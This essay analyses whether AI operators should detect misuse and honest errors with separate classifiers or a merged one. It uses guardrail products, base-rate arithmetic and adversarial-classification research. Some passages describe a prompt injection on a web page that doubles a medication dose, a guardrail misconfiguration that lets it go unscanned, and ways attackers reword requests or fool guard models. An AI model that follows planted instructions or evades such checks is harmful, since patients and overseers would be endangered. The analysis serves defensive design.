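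Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. That is encouraging, but clinicians can agree with a wrong recommendation, and we can infer little from the figure about how serious the other cases were. The "no serious adverse events" test is also weaker than it sounds at the first stage. If 100 patients pass through without one, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In the third stage, if 10 of a month's prescriptions are wrong and none leads to a reported side effect, a 10% sample would miss all 10 about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Sampling would probably catch a recurring AI mistake within a few months, which may be soon enough for acne cream.

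Nolla's contract with the state, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also separates safety from security. One set of duties covers testing, quality control and oversight to protect users from harm, while another covers cybersecurity, including data leaks and checks for software tampering. The company can't use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, so it has a direct reason to look for honest errors.

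The pilot only partly supports using separate detectors. Physicians can look for bad prescriptions without a misuse classifier. But the short list of medicines protects against both mistakes and attacks, because someone who manipulates the AI can still get only acne treatment. General chatbots can't be restricted nearly as much, because people use them to talk about almost anything.

### Fake accounts and sincere falsehoods

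Facebook faced a similar choice after the 2016 US election, when it found that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, had used fake accounts to buy political advertisements. Facebook said in 2017 that most of the advertisements could have stayed up if real people had run them under their own names. A filter based only on the text would therefore have had little basis for removing them.

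Facebook came to call this "coordinated inauthentic behavior", which it defined as groups of accounts working together to mislead people about who they are or what they are doing. Its investigators looked for evidence such as shared administrators, false identities and accounts that acted together. When they found a network, they removed all of it, including true posts. Nathaniel Gleicher, then the company's head of cybersecurity policy, said in 2018 that Facebook removed such networks because of their deceptive behavior, not because of what they posted.

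A person who sincerely shared a false story got a milder response. From late 2016 Facebook sent suspect stories to outside fact-checkers, then labelled the false ones and showed them to fewer people. In 2021 Twitter, now X, launched the programme now called Community Notes, in which users write corrections. A note appears under a post only if users who have tended to disagree in the past agree that it is helpful. Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced in January 2025 that it would replace its US fact-checkers with a similar system. It still kept the job of judging truth separate from that of detecting fake accounts.

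The reason for the division also applies to AI. Banning someone makes sense if they run fifty fake accounts, but makes little sense if they believed a false story about vaccines. Similarly, OpenAI bans accounts for misuse, but it would make little sense to ban a patient because the chatbot gave them a wrong dose.

Some cases also don't fit the division. Real Americans shared the Russian posts in good faith, so the same false message could start with a deceiver and reach most of its readers through honest people. In 2021 Facebook needed a new policy, on "coordinated social harm", to remove a network linked to Querdenken, a German movement against COVID-19 restrictions. Its two existing systems didn't cover the case. The people involved largely used their real accounts, so the rules on fake identities didn't fit, and judging their posts one at a time missed the coordinated effort.

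Platforms can also watch an account for months and see whom it works with, which many AI operators can't do. A chatbot's classifier often has only one conversation to go on, and in a prompt injection the attacker isn't the user.

### Cases that fall between separate detectors

The main objection to separate detectors is that some harms, such as Querdenken, belong to neither. The hidden instruction that doubles a patient's dose can be another example if the attacker has also altered the source that the error detector relies on.

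Supporters of separation have a good reply for most of these cases, which is to run every detector on every exchange and have each look for its own kind of evidence, without first deciding which kind of harm is involved. The dose check then looks for a wrong number whatever caused it, and a dedicated detector scans the web page for hidden instructions. This gives two chances to catch the same problem. If each detector catches 80% of such cases and their misses are independent, only 4% get past both. If they tend to miss the same cases, the figure could be as high as 20%, which is why OpenAI's effort to decorrelate its safeguards matters. Running both detectors can also produce more false alarms, since two detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless exchanges will together flag up to 2%.

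This reply also correctly explains many gaps. A clinic with only a misuse filter misses wrong doses because it has no error detector, and a single classifier not trained on wrong doses would miss them too. Running both detectors on everything also requires no router like the one in the comparison by Mo and colleagues, though it takes more computation.

The reply doesn't cover cases where each detector finds weak evidence of an attack but neither finds enough to act. Suppose a certain kind of phrasing in a web page is 3 times as common in attacks as in normal traffic, and a small departure from the usual dose is also 3 times as common. If the two signs are independent, the combination is 9 times as common in attacks. An operator who acts only on evidence stronger than 5 to 1 would stop the exchange if one system checked for both signs, but two detectors that never share results would each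 have evidence of only 3 to 1 and let it pass. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in real traffic. To catch these cases, the operator needs a system that reads both scores, which means the detectors are no longer fully separate.

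## The case for one shared layer with separate decisions

An operator can put both scores in one shared layer and make a separate decision on each, without adding them up. Each decision needs an owner who sets the threshold and answers for its mistakes. In a hospital, the security team might own the misuse check and the pharmacy the dose check. Because the layer records both scores, it can also act on a combination of weak signs.

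### Bedrock and Azure

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, rents out AI models through a service called Bedrock and sells a screening layer for them called Guardrails. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six kinds of safeguard. The content filters cover hate, insults, sexual material, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. A grounding check looks for replies that a supplied document doesn't support, and another check tests replies against a set of logical rules. The other three screen for banned topics, banned words and personal data. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the layer runs its checks on the user's message in parallel. If any check blocks the message, the model never receives it. Otherwise, the model replies and the layer checks the reply.

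The operator sets these checks separately. Each content filter sorts text into four levels of confidence, from none to high. AWS's example is a statement that rates high for hate but low for insults. The prompt-attack filter has its own threshold, and the operator can choose to block an attack or only report it, according to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. The grounding check uses a different scale, on which a high score is good. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the operator picks a minimum between 0 and 0.99, and any reply that scores below it counts as a hallucination.

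The separation is weaker at the last step, because a guardrail has only one message for all blocked replies. A patient whose answer wasn't supported by the leaflet sees the same message as someone whose answer contained violence. To treat them differently, the operator has to set the grounding check to report without blocking, then write software that decides what to do next.

Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety* similarly separates harmful content, attacks (which its Prompt Shields feature looks for) and ungrounded replies. According to Turbo360's *AI Content Safety*, the product scores the severity of harmful content from 0 to 7 in each of four categories, and the operator can adjust the thresholds. The groundedness detector is a separate language model, so one product covers both harmful content and error but uses different models for them. The response can also differ, since Microsoft's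 *Use Groundedness detection (preview)* describes a feature that uses the source documents to correct unsupported text.

These products show that the design is practical. They don't show that the checks are accurate.

### One model, several written policies

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also shares the model. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models, free to download, that take a written policy and a piece of text and return a verdict with reasons. As with Granite Guardian, the operator can change what the model looks for by editing text, without retraining it. But gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't give a probability as Granite Guardian does, so an operator who wants it to be stricter has to reword the policy instead of lowering a threshold.

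A hospital could run the model twice on each reply, once with a policy about helping to harm someone and once with a policy that flags any dose the attached leaflet doesn't support. The second policy needs the leaflet because the model is a poor source of facts. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger version, without internet access, gave wrong answers to 82% of a set of short factual questions.

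Running a reasoning model on everything takes a lot of computing. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of the total. OpenAI limits this by using fast topic classifiers, like the one in GPT-5.6's safeguards, to select what the reasoning model checks. A hospital that copied this arrangement would need another filter for doses, because one built for self-harm would seldom send the reasoning model an innocent question about heart medicine.

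Putting both policies into one prompt and asking which rules the reply breaks would take less compute. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents a guard that works this way. But this may reduce accuracy. When OpenAI gave gpt-oss-safeguard several policies at once, the larger version got all of them right for 46.3% of texts. That measure is strict, because a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only about 47% of the time if its errors were independent.

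In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on policies that averaged between 16 and 33 rules. Its list of broken rules closely matched the correct one 23.6% of the time when it read the whole policy and 52.4% of the time when it judged one rule at a time. Some of that gain probably came from the researchers having already gathered the relevant parts of the policy for the one-rule version. GPT-5.5, a much more capable model, barely improved, from 54.2% to 55.5%. A hospital with two short policies has an easier job, but if it uses a small guard model, it should still make two calls.

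### A hospital chatbot's reply

Suppose a hospital gives heart patients a chatbot that answers from the hospital's leaflets. A patient asks what to do about her swollen ankles, and the chatbot tells her to take a second water tablet in the evening. The leaflet gives the dose as one tablet a day and doesn't mention a second. The reply scores 0.02 for misuse and 0.6 for being ungrounded.

A merged layer has to turn these into one number. If it treats them as independent probabilities, the chance that at least one thing is wrong is:

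1 − (0.98 × 0.40) = 0.608

With a threshold of 0.5, the layer blocks the reply, and the patient reads that the chatbot can't help with her request. This stops a bad answer, but swollen ankles can be a sign of worsening heart failure, and nobody at the hospital knows she asked.

With separate decisions, the misuse score of 0.02 is far below the misuse threshold, so the security team takes no action. The error score of 0.6 is above the pharmacy's threshold, which might be 0.3, so the layer holds back the advice about a second tablet, shows her the passage on the daily dose, and sends her question to a pharmacist with the draft reply attached.

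If the scores were reversed, with 0.6 for misuse and 0.02 for being ungrounded, the merged number would still be 0.608. But showing the source would then give the information to a suspected poisoner, and a pharmacist would be the wrong person to call.

The plan depends on having a pharmacist free to answer. If the chatbot writes 2,000 replies a day and 5% of them cross the threshold, the pharmacist gets 100 questions a day, which would take more than eight hours at five minutes each. The hospital might have to send the pharmacist only the questions about doses and just show the source for the rest, much as some hospitals interrupt doctors only for the most serious drug alerts.

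### Failing on both tasks at once

A shared model can fail at both jobs at once. If an attacker finds wording that makes it return "safe" for anything, the hospital loses both its misuse check and its dose check. A change in input format can do similar damage without an attacker. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that a guard trained on one kind of input often fails on others, even when the harm is identical. If the hospital replaced its chatbot with an agent that could order prescriptions, both checks might get worse.

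Using separate models inside one product reduces this risk, but a shared layer can also fail if it is misconfigured. In Bedrock, the grounding check compares responses against text that the operator marks as a grounding source. All the other checks, including the one for prompt attacks, skip that text unless the operator also marks it for them to check.

Suppose the hospital's chatbot also retrieves web pages, and one of them contains a hidden instruction to double the dose. If the hospital has marked the page only as a source, the prompt-attack filter never scans it, and the grounding check finds that the page supports the doubled dose. Marking the page for both checks gives the filter a chance to catch the instruction. This probably wouldn't help if the attacker had only changed the dose stated on the page, since there would be no instruction to find.

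The best reply to this objection is that a shared layer can keep some parts separate. The hospital can use one model for most checks and still compare doses with an outside drug database.

### Interference between tasks

Retraining a shared model for one job can change how well it does another. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by retraining its gpt-oss models to label content, then tested both versions as chatbots. The larger model improved from 83% to 99% at keeping its hidden instructions secret, but fell from 91% to 81% at resisting users' attempts to trick it into writing a phrase that a system instruction prohibited. When the instruction came from the developer instead, the smaller model fell from 66% to 44%. OpenAI could not explain the decline. The retrained models are not meant for chatting, so these figures don't measure how well they classify content.

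Training one model on several tasks can also help. In *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing*, O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) compared small classifiers trained for one task each with a single model trained on many. Across seven public tests, the average F1 score (out of 100) was 82.0 for the single-task classifiers and 90.5 for the multi-task model. The table gives some of these results and one from the researchers' own prompt-injection test.

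| Test | One model per task | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic messages (ToxicChat) | 81.4 | 97.2 |
| Harmful content (OpenAI's moderation set) | 70.2 | 87.2 |
| Harmful content (BeaverTails) | 77.8 | 76.2 |
| Prompt injection (DeepSet) | 80.1 | 91.7 |
| Prompt injection (the researchers' own test) | 88.3 | 87.3 |

The losses are small, and the one on BeaverTails became a six-point gain when O'Neill and colleagues used a different base model. The gains are harder to interpret, because the shared model was also trained on a million artificial examples that weren't used to train the others. None of the tasks tested groundedness, so the results don't show how training on misuse would affect a hospital's dose check.

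Another design prevents one kind of interference. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that processes an exchange once, then answers each written question about it in a separate branch. The branches can draw on the exchange but not on one another, so adding a question about misuse cannot change the answer to one about a dose. On one high-end chip, the version with 4 billion parameters checked 1,000 questions against a text of about 4,000 tokens in 1.8 seconds.

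Retraining breaks this isolation because it could shift every verdict at once. Pitis and colleagues tested their verifier on both harmful content and groundedness, but they fine-tuned a separate copy for each, so they didn't measure how one copy would do at both. In recorded calls about insurance benefits, even their best version approved about 20% of the violations, mostly with high confidence. They recommend it for monitoring and escalation, not as the only barrier.

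Some guards also keep applying the rules they learned in training when the policy changes. *LPG* (2026) tested this by deleting the policy rule that an unsafe text had broken, so that the correct verdict became "safe". A general-purpose model with 4 billion parameters changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and a specialised guard twice its size did so in 36%. A guard like that might flag a wrong dose under the misuse policy just because the dose looks dangerous. The hospital could check for this by running the guard with the misuse policy on a batch of honest dosing errors and counting the flags.

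The same kind of test is the main safeguard against problems from retraining. The hospital can keep a fixed set of examples for each problem, test on both sets after every change, and reject any change that makes either result much worse. With Bedrock, it would need to repeat the tests on a schedule because AWS updates the underlying models automatically.

### Settings nobody changes

Separate thresholds help little if operators never adjust them. Bedrock's grounding check has two versions, and an operator who doesn't choose gets the older one, Classic. Classic marks replies down for reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing, and AWS warns that it doesn't support conversational uses. A hospital that turned on the check for its chatbot and changed nothing else could block good answers. A hospital that had chosen the newer version would return to Classic if it later updated the guardrail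 through AWS's API without specifying the version.

Audits can catch some of this neglect. Trend Micro, a security company, has a rule that reports Bedrock content filters set below medium. But a hospital can't learn from an audit whether medium is right for its patients. AWS suggests starting at 0.7 for conversational uses of the newer grounding check and testing on one's own data, which takes staff time. A single classifier has an advantage here because it has only one threshold to maintain. Giving each check an owner is a reasonable answer, provided the owner also sees the complaints and the missed cases.

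### Two flags on one reply

Sometimes a reply crosses both thresholds, and the two responses conflict. If the reply is a botched poison recipe, the error check would send the draft back for correction, and the correction would make the recipe work. The misuse decision therefore has to come first, and the layer shouldn't correct a reply or show its source until the misuse check has cleared it. For the hospital, the rule could look like this:

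| Misuse flag | Ungrounded flag | What the layer does |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Sends the reply |
| No | Yes | Shows the source and asks a pharmacist |
| Yes | No | Holds the reply for the security team |
| Yes | Yes | Holds the reply for the security team, without correcting it |

The hospital should write this rule in ordinary software and keep it out of the policy the model reads. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 identified the exact set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, but in only 35.3% when the policies included exceptions and conditions. Models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, and missed other details that ruled it out. The verifier that Pitis and colleagues built doesn't handle dependencies between questions.

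The rule also needs an exception for emergencies. If a message suggests somebody has already taken too much of a medicine, the layer should give emergency advice regardless of the misuse score, because a poisoner's victim needs that advice as much as a patient who misread the leaflet.

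## How rare each problem is, and what a single threshold does

OpenAI's published figures suggest that roughly one ChatGPT reply in 20 contains a factual error, while fewer than one in 1,000 breaks the company's rules on harassment or sexual content. False alarms make up a larger share of a detector's flags when a problem is rare, so a threshold that works well for factual errors can be useless for misuse.

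### How often misuse appears

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast how often the model would break its content rules. It took past conversations with the older GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break the harassment policy. About 70 would contain disallowed sexual content, up from about 50 for GPT-5.5, and about 20 would be disallowed replies about mental health, down from about 30. When OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5.5, whose real rates it already knew, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.2.

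OpenAI warns that its labels may be imprecise for such rare behaviour. If a labeller wrongly marked one harmless reply in 10,000, those errors alone would produce 10 reported violations per 100,000 replies, more than the whole forecast for harassment.

These figures also count bad replies, and attempts at misuse could be much more common. If the model refuses nine out of ten requests for harassing messages, 8.6 bad replies imply 86 attempts. Some bad replies involve no misuse, such as when a chatbot breaks the mental health policy by responding badly to someone in distress, which is closer to honest error. OpenAI also sampled only users who let it use their data to improve its models, and someone planning a crime may be more likely than other users to opt out.

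Misuse involving weapons is probably much rarer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent in those chats. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about nine per million chats. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though they thought a handful were potentially dual-use. However, contractors aren't typical of the public, and the search may have missed some misuse.

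Even a careful investigation can fail to establish how many cases are real. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a search of 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions". The search found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential.

In one of several such projects that Anthropic describes in detail, researchers at a military institute planned to look for mutations that help the chikungunya virus spread and evade the immune system. The findings could help with vaccines or make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic banned the accounts but does not claim that the scientists in its case studies meant harm. It points out that researchers may not know the purpose of their own work. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of scientists on biological weapons,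 and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Anthropic concludes that in highly technical fields like this, nobody can reliably identify a user's intent from the conversation.

The figure of 35 can't be compared with OpenAI's rates, because it counts research efforts and Anthropic doesn't say how many it searched through. One bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. That could be one case or thousands, depending on whether we count people or messages.

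### How often answers are wrong

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how often the company's models made factual errors on prompts typical of ChatGPT traffic, with another model checking the replies against the web. OpenAI found at least one major factual error in 4.8% of replies from GPT-5 Thinking, which reasons before answering, and in 11.6% from the faster main version. People who checked the same claims agreed with the grading model 75% of the time. Where they disagreed, OpenAI found that the grader tended to catch real errors that people had missed.

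OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that 6.1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers contained errors with web search, and 12.0% without it. These rates are not directly comparable with the 4.8% OpenAI reported for GPT-5 Thinking four months earlier, because the measurements differ. Aigazine, reporting on OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, gives a rate of 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking.

The choice of unit can matter even more, as OpenAI's own figures show:

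| Model | What OpenAI counted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | Replies with a major error, with web access | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Individual claims with any error, with web access | 4.5% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Answers to short factual questions, without web access | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Replies with errors, with search | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Replies with errors, without search | 12.0% |

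A low error rate per claim can still mean many faulty replies. If a reply makes seven claims and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^7, or about 7%. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing has a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas, which include law and tax but not medicine. OpenAI usually calculates that rate per claim, so it's hard to tell how many replies contain an error.

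OpenAI has published less about ordinary traffic for newer models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison again covers only user-reported mistakes, where OpenAI expects much higher error rates than in normal use. The best current models probably make errors in fewer than 6% of replies, but we can't tell from these tests how far below 6% the rate is.

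None of these rates measures harm. A reply can count as faulty for a wrong date in a school essay or a wrong dose of heart medicine, and most factual errors probably hurt nobody.

### A million turns

Suppose an operator screens 1,000,000 turns, each consisting of a user's message and the chatbot's reply. Misuse occurs in 100 of them, close to OpenAI's forecast for harassment, and honest error in 50,000, close to the rate for GPT-5 Thinking. The performance of the two detectors is invented:

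| | Misuse detector | Error detector |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 50,000 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 5% |
| True cases flagged | 90 | 35,000 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | 47,500 |
| Total flags | about 1,090 | 82,500 |
| Precision | 8% | 42% |

The misuse detector is better on both sensitivity and false positive rate, yet more than nine in ten of its flags are false.

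Suppose the operator's staff can review 1,000 turns. If they pick at random from the misuse detector's flags, they will find about 83 cases of misuse. If the operator has put all the flags into one queue of about 83,500 different turns, 1,000 random reviews will find about one case of misuse.

Sorting the merged queue by the probability that something is wrong would help a little compared with picking turns at random. An error flag is right 42% of the time and a misuse flag 8% of the time, so turns with only a misuse flag would go to the bottom. Reviewers would start with the turns that both detectors had flagged. If the detectors' results are independent, there would be about 90 of these, including about seven cases of misuse. Reviewers would spend the rest of their time on turns with only an error flag.

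The advantage of a separate queue depends on how good the misuse detector is:

| Misuse cases per million turns | Misuse detector's false positive rate | Cases found in 1,000 reviews of a separate queue | Cases found in 1,000 reviews of a merged queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 83 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 474 | 11 |
| 100 | 1% | 9 | 1 |

The separate queue does better in every row, by a factor of about 80 in the first two but only 9 in the last. An operator with a poor misuse detector would gain more from improving the detector than from separating the queues.

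Better chatbots alone wouldn't solve the problem. Even if the chatbot made no errors, an error detector with a 5% false positive rate would flag about 50,000 turns per million, so the merged queue would stay crowded until somebody raised the threshold. Changing the model can also make a threshold that used to work unsuitable. By the same measurement, 22.0% of replies from OpenAI's earlier o3 model had a major error, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5 Thinking. The same detector's precision would fall from about 80% on o3 to 41% on GPT-5 Thinking.

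If the operator blocks every flagged turn, it also has to limit the number of flags. Suppose a merged layer can block at most 1,000 turns per million before too many users complain. That limit is fairly generous for a misuse filter, since *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported a refusal rate of half that. But even if every block stopped a real error, the layer would catch only 1,000 of the 50,000 errors, or 2%. To stop 70% of them, it would have to block 35,000 turns even with no false alarms.

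### The base-rate fallacy

The misuse detector's low precision follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence. With b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false positive rate:

precision = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates unless f is tiny too. Statisticians call overlooking this the base-rate fallacy.

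Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied the formula to software that detects break-ins on computer networks. In the paper's example, a small network produces 1,000,000 log entries a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects about 10 entries. Even if the software catches every intrusion, only 66% of its alarms are true at a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000, and only about 2% are true at 1 in 1,000. Sensitivity matters much less. At the lower false positive rate, cutting sensitivity from 100% to 70% reduces the share of true alarms only from 66% to 58%.

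By the same calculation, the misuse detector in the million-turn example would need a false positive rate of about 0.009% for half of its flags to be true. For the error detector, the rate could be 3.7%, about 400 times higher. A single classifier with one threshold has one false positive rate, so it can't meet both targets.

Axelsson thought a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore them all, much as clinicians often do with drug alerts. This was a reasonable guess, but it was based on studies of places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had yet tested it in intrusion detection.

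One way to cope with a low base rate is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later paper on the same problem, proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal, which is too costly, or ignoring signals, which makes the software useless.

Waiting for a second flag can help with misuse, as a rough calculation shows. In the million-turn example, one flag raises the chance of misuse from 1 in 10,000 to about 8%. If the user misuses the chatbot in either every turn or none, a second, independent flag raises it to about 99%. Real flags are rarely independent, since a virologist who sets off the detector once with a harmless question will probably do so again.

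Waiting for more flags helps much less with honest error. A second doubtful answer to the same patient is little evidence of whether the first was wrong, and the patient may have taken the tablets by then. An operator therefore has good reason to let misuse flags accumulate by account but correct a doubtful dose immediately, and a single rule about when to act would be wrong for one of these.

### What a missed case costs

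An operator should flag a turn when the expected harm from letting it pass is greater than the expected harm from flagging it. The threshold therefore depends on how serious a problem is as well as how rare it is, and missing a poisoner may be much worse than missing a factual error.

Let p be the probability of misuse in a given turn and q the probability of honest error. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed case of misuse 10,000 and a missed error 10. Suppose also that flagging a turn prevents the harm, and that no turn involves both problems. Then:

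- Letting the turn pass has an expected cost of 10,000p + 10q.
- Flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − p − q, since a false alarm happens only when nothing is wrong.

So the operator should flag the turn when 10,000p + 10q > 1 − p − q. In case A, someone asks an odd question about a poison, and the chance of misuse (p) is 0.001. In case B, a student asks for the date of a treaty, and the chance that the answer is wrong (q) is 0.05.

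| | Chance that something is wrong | Cost of passing | Cost of flagging | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.1% | 10 | 0.999 | Flag |
| Case B | 5% | 0.5 | 0.95 | Pass |

A merged classifier that scores "the probability that something is wrong" gives A a score of 0.001 and B a score of 0.05. Because B scores higher, no threshold can flag A and pass B. A threshold between the two scores does the reverse, which is wrong in both cases. More training wouldn't help, because both probabilities are already correct. The decision depends on which kind of problem is likely, and the merged score doesn't include that information.

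The conflict remains for any weighting that makes a missed case of misuse worse than 999 false alarms and a missed error less bad than 19. It disappears if the two kinds of miss are equally bad, each as bad as C false alarms. The operator should then flag a turn when C(p + q) > 1 − (p + q). This depends only on the total, p + q, so the operator needs only a single score for "something is wrong".

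Under the rule, an operator with only one problem to consider should flag a turn for misuse when p is above 1/10,001, or about 0.01%, and for error when q is above 1/11, or about 9%.

This argument doesn't depend on intent. A wrong dose of heart medicine can do far more harm than an insulting message, so an operator that put every error in one group and every misuse in another would still be combining problems that differ widely in harm. The arithmetic supports grouping problems by how much harm they do, which may require more than two estimates. A fatal dose and a poisoning might then belong in the same group, if the same action could prevent both.

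### A single score that works

A supporter of one classifier can reply that a merged score doesn't have to be a probability. It could estimate expected harm, and the cost rule shows how to calculate it. Collecting the terms gives:

10,001p + 11q > 1

The left side is a single score, which the operator can compare with one threshold to make the final decision. Case A scores about 10 and case B scores 0.55, so the operator flags A and passes B. This is a real answer to the objection, but calculating the score requires separate estimates of p and q.

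A developer could try to train a classifier to predict the weighted total without estimating the two probabilities. That might work, but it would fix the weights during training. If a hospital later decided to give a missed dosing error a weight of 100 instead of 10, it would have to retrain the classifier. With separate estimates, it would only have to change one number in a formula.

The weighted sum also depends heavily on the accuracy of p. If the true chance of misuse is 1 in 100,000 and the detector reports 1 in 1,000, the first term in the sum is about 10 instead of 0.1, and the operator flags a harmless turn. Such mistakes are hard to find. To be 95% confident that the rate of misuse in some group of turns is below 1 in 10,000, reviewers would need to read about 30,000 of them without finding any misuse. To be equally confident that an error rate is below 9%, they would need to read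 only about 32 turns without finding an error.

An operator can use the sum to decide whether to act, but not how. Suppose the operator can also correct a reply by checking it against a source. This fixes 90% of errors, does nothing about misuse, and adds a delay that counts as a loss of 0.2. One turn has an error probability of 0.2 and another has a misuse probability of 0.0002, so letting either pass has an expected loss of 2.

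| | Pass | Correct | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible error (q = 0.2) | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Possible misuse (p = 0.0002) | 2 | 2.2 | about 1 |

Two turns that need different responses get almost the same score, here about 2, as with the hospital chatbot's merged score. The weighted sum is enough only when the same action suits both problems, such as when the operator can only withhold the reply.

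### What an operator would have to measure

The missing experiment on merged and separate detectors would have to use a random sample of real traffic to show how large these effects are in practice. The operator would also need to count attempts and harmful replies separately and grade errors by severity, so that a wrong date counted less than a wrong medication dose.

A random sample large enough to evaluate error detection would be too small to evaluate misuse detection. At the rates in the million-turn example, 10,000 random turns would contain about 500 errors and one case of misuse. The operator could read every misuse flag to measure precision, but measuring sensitivity requires finding the cases that the detector missed. There are only 10 of those in the million turns, so reading 10,000 turns that the detector passed would usually turn up none. The operator could estimate sensitivity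 with staged attacks, if they resemble what real attackers do.

The harm from errors is harder to measure than the rates, and people will disagree about it. An operator can at least publish the harm figures it assumed and show whether its decisions change when those figures are 10 times higher or lower.

The experiment should also give both designs the same 1,000 reviews and compare how much harm each prevents. For a fair comparison, the merged design should sort its queue by expected harm. If it prevented nearly as much harm as the separate queues, rarity would no longer be a good reason to separate misuse from error, and the choice would depend more on whether the two need different responses.

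## Whether the source of harm adapts to the detector

A detector that catches 70% of wrong doses this month will probably catch about 70% next month, because a wrong dose doesn't change when somebody installs a dose check. But one that catches 90% of misuse may do much worse next month, because people can reword blocked requests and try again. If so, the two jobs need different tests, and perhaps different rules about what the operator reveals.

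### The spammer's next move

Most classifiers are trained on the assumption that future cases will resemble past ones. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) drops this assumption for harmful cases and treats classification as a game between the classifier and an adversary, who studies the classifier and alters harmful cases to get past it.

In this game, correct labels raise the classifier's score and wrong ones lower it. Blocking an honest email can lower it much more than letting spam through. The adversary's score rises when spam gets through but falls with every change made to the message, for instance because the message becomes longer or less persuasive.

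Suppose a filter adds up points for the words in an email and blocks any email that scores above 0. "Free" scores 3 and "pills" scores 2. Words common in honest mail have negative scores, such as −2 for "grammar", −2 for "seminar" and −1 for "thesis". An email offering free pills scores 5, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds those three words, the score falls to 0 and the email gets through. If the spammer loses 1 for each added word and gains 20 when the email gets through, adding them yields a net gain of 17.

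The adversary's best response is to find the cheapest set of changes that gets the message through, and to make them if they cost less than the gain. The classifier can then work out what the adversary would do and look for the result. For each email x′ it receives, it calculates:

P(x′ | spam, after changes) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would send as x′

Here P(x | spam) is how often spammers would write x if there were no filter to avoid. Hardly any ordinary spam mentions free pills alongside grammar, a seminar and a thesis. But a spammer who had studied the first filter would send such an email, so the new filter treats it as likely spam.

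Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 honest messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer could add up to 20 words or replace up to 20 with synonyms. These are the results when blocking an honest email cost ten times as much as missing a spam:

| Filter | What the spammer did | Spam missed (of 481) | Honest emails blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 94 | 2 |
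| Ordinary | Added words | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware | Added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Used synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware | Used synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The ordinary filter went from catching most of the spam to catching none. The adversary-aware filter recovered all of that loss when the spammer added words, and most of it when the spammer used synonyms.

This result is optimistic for the defender, who knew the spammer's costs and method. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides play repeated rounds, neither settled on a stable strategy. Words that the spammer had added became suspicious, so the spammer dropped them, then used them again once they looked innocent. The model also unrealistically assumes that the attacker starts with perfect knowledge of the filter, but Lowd and Meek showed in *Adversarial Learning* that an attacker can efficiently learn enough about a simple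 filter to evade it.

Retraining on recent traffic helps only partly. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods for keeping up with changing data account for change over time, but not for change that the classifier provokes.

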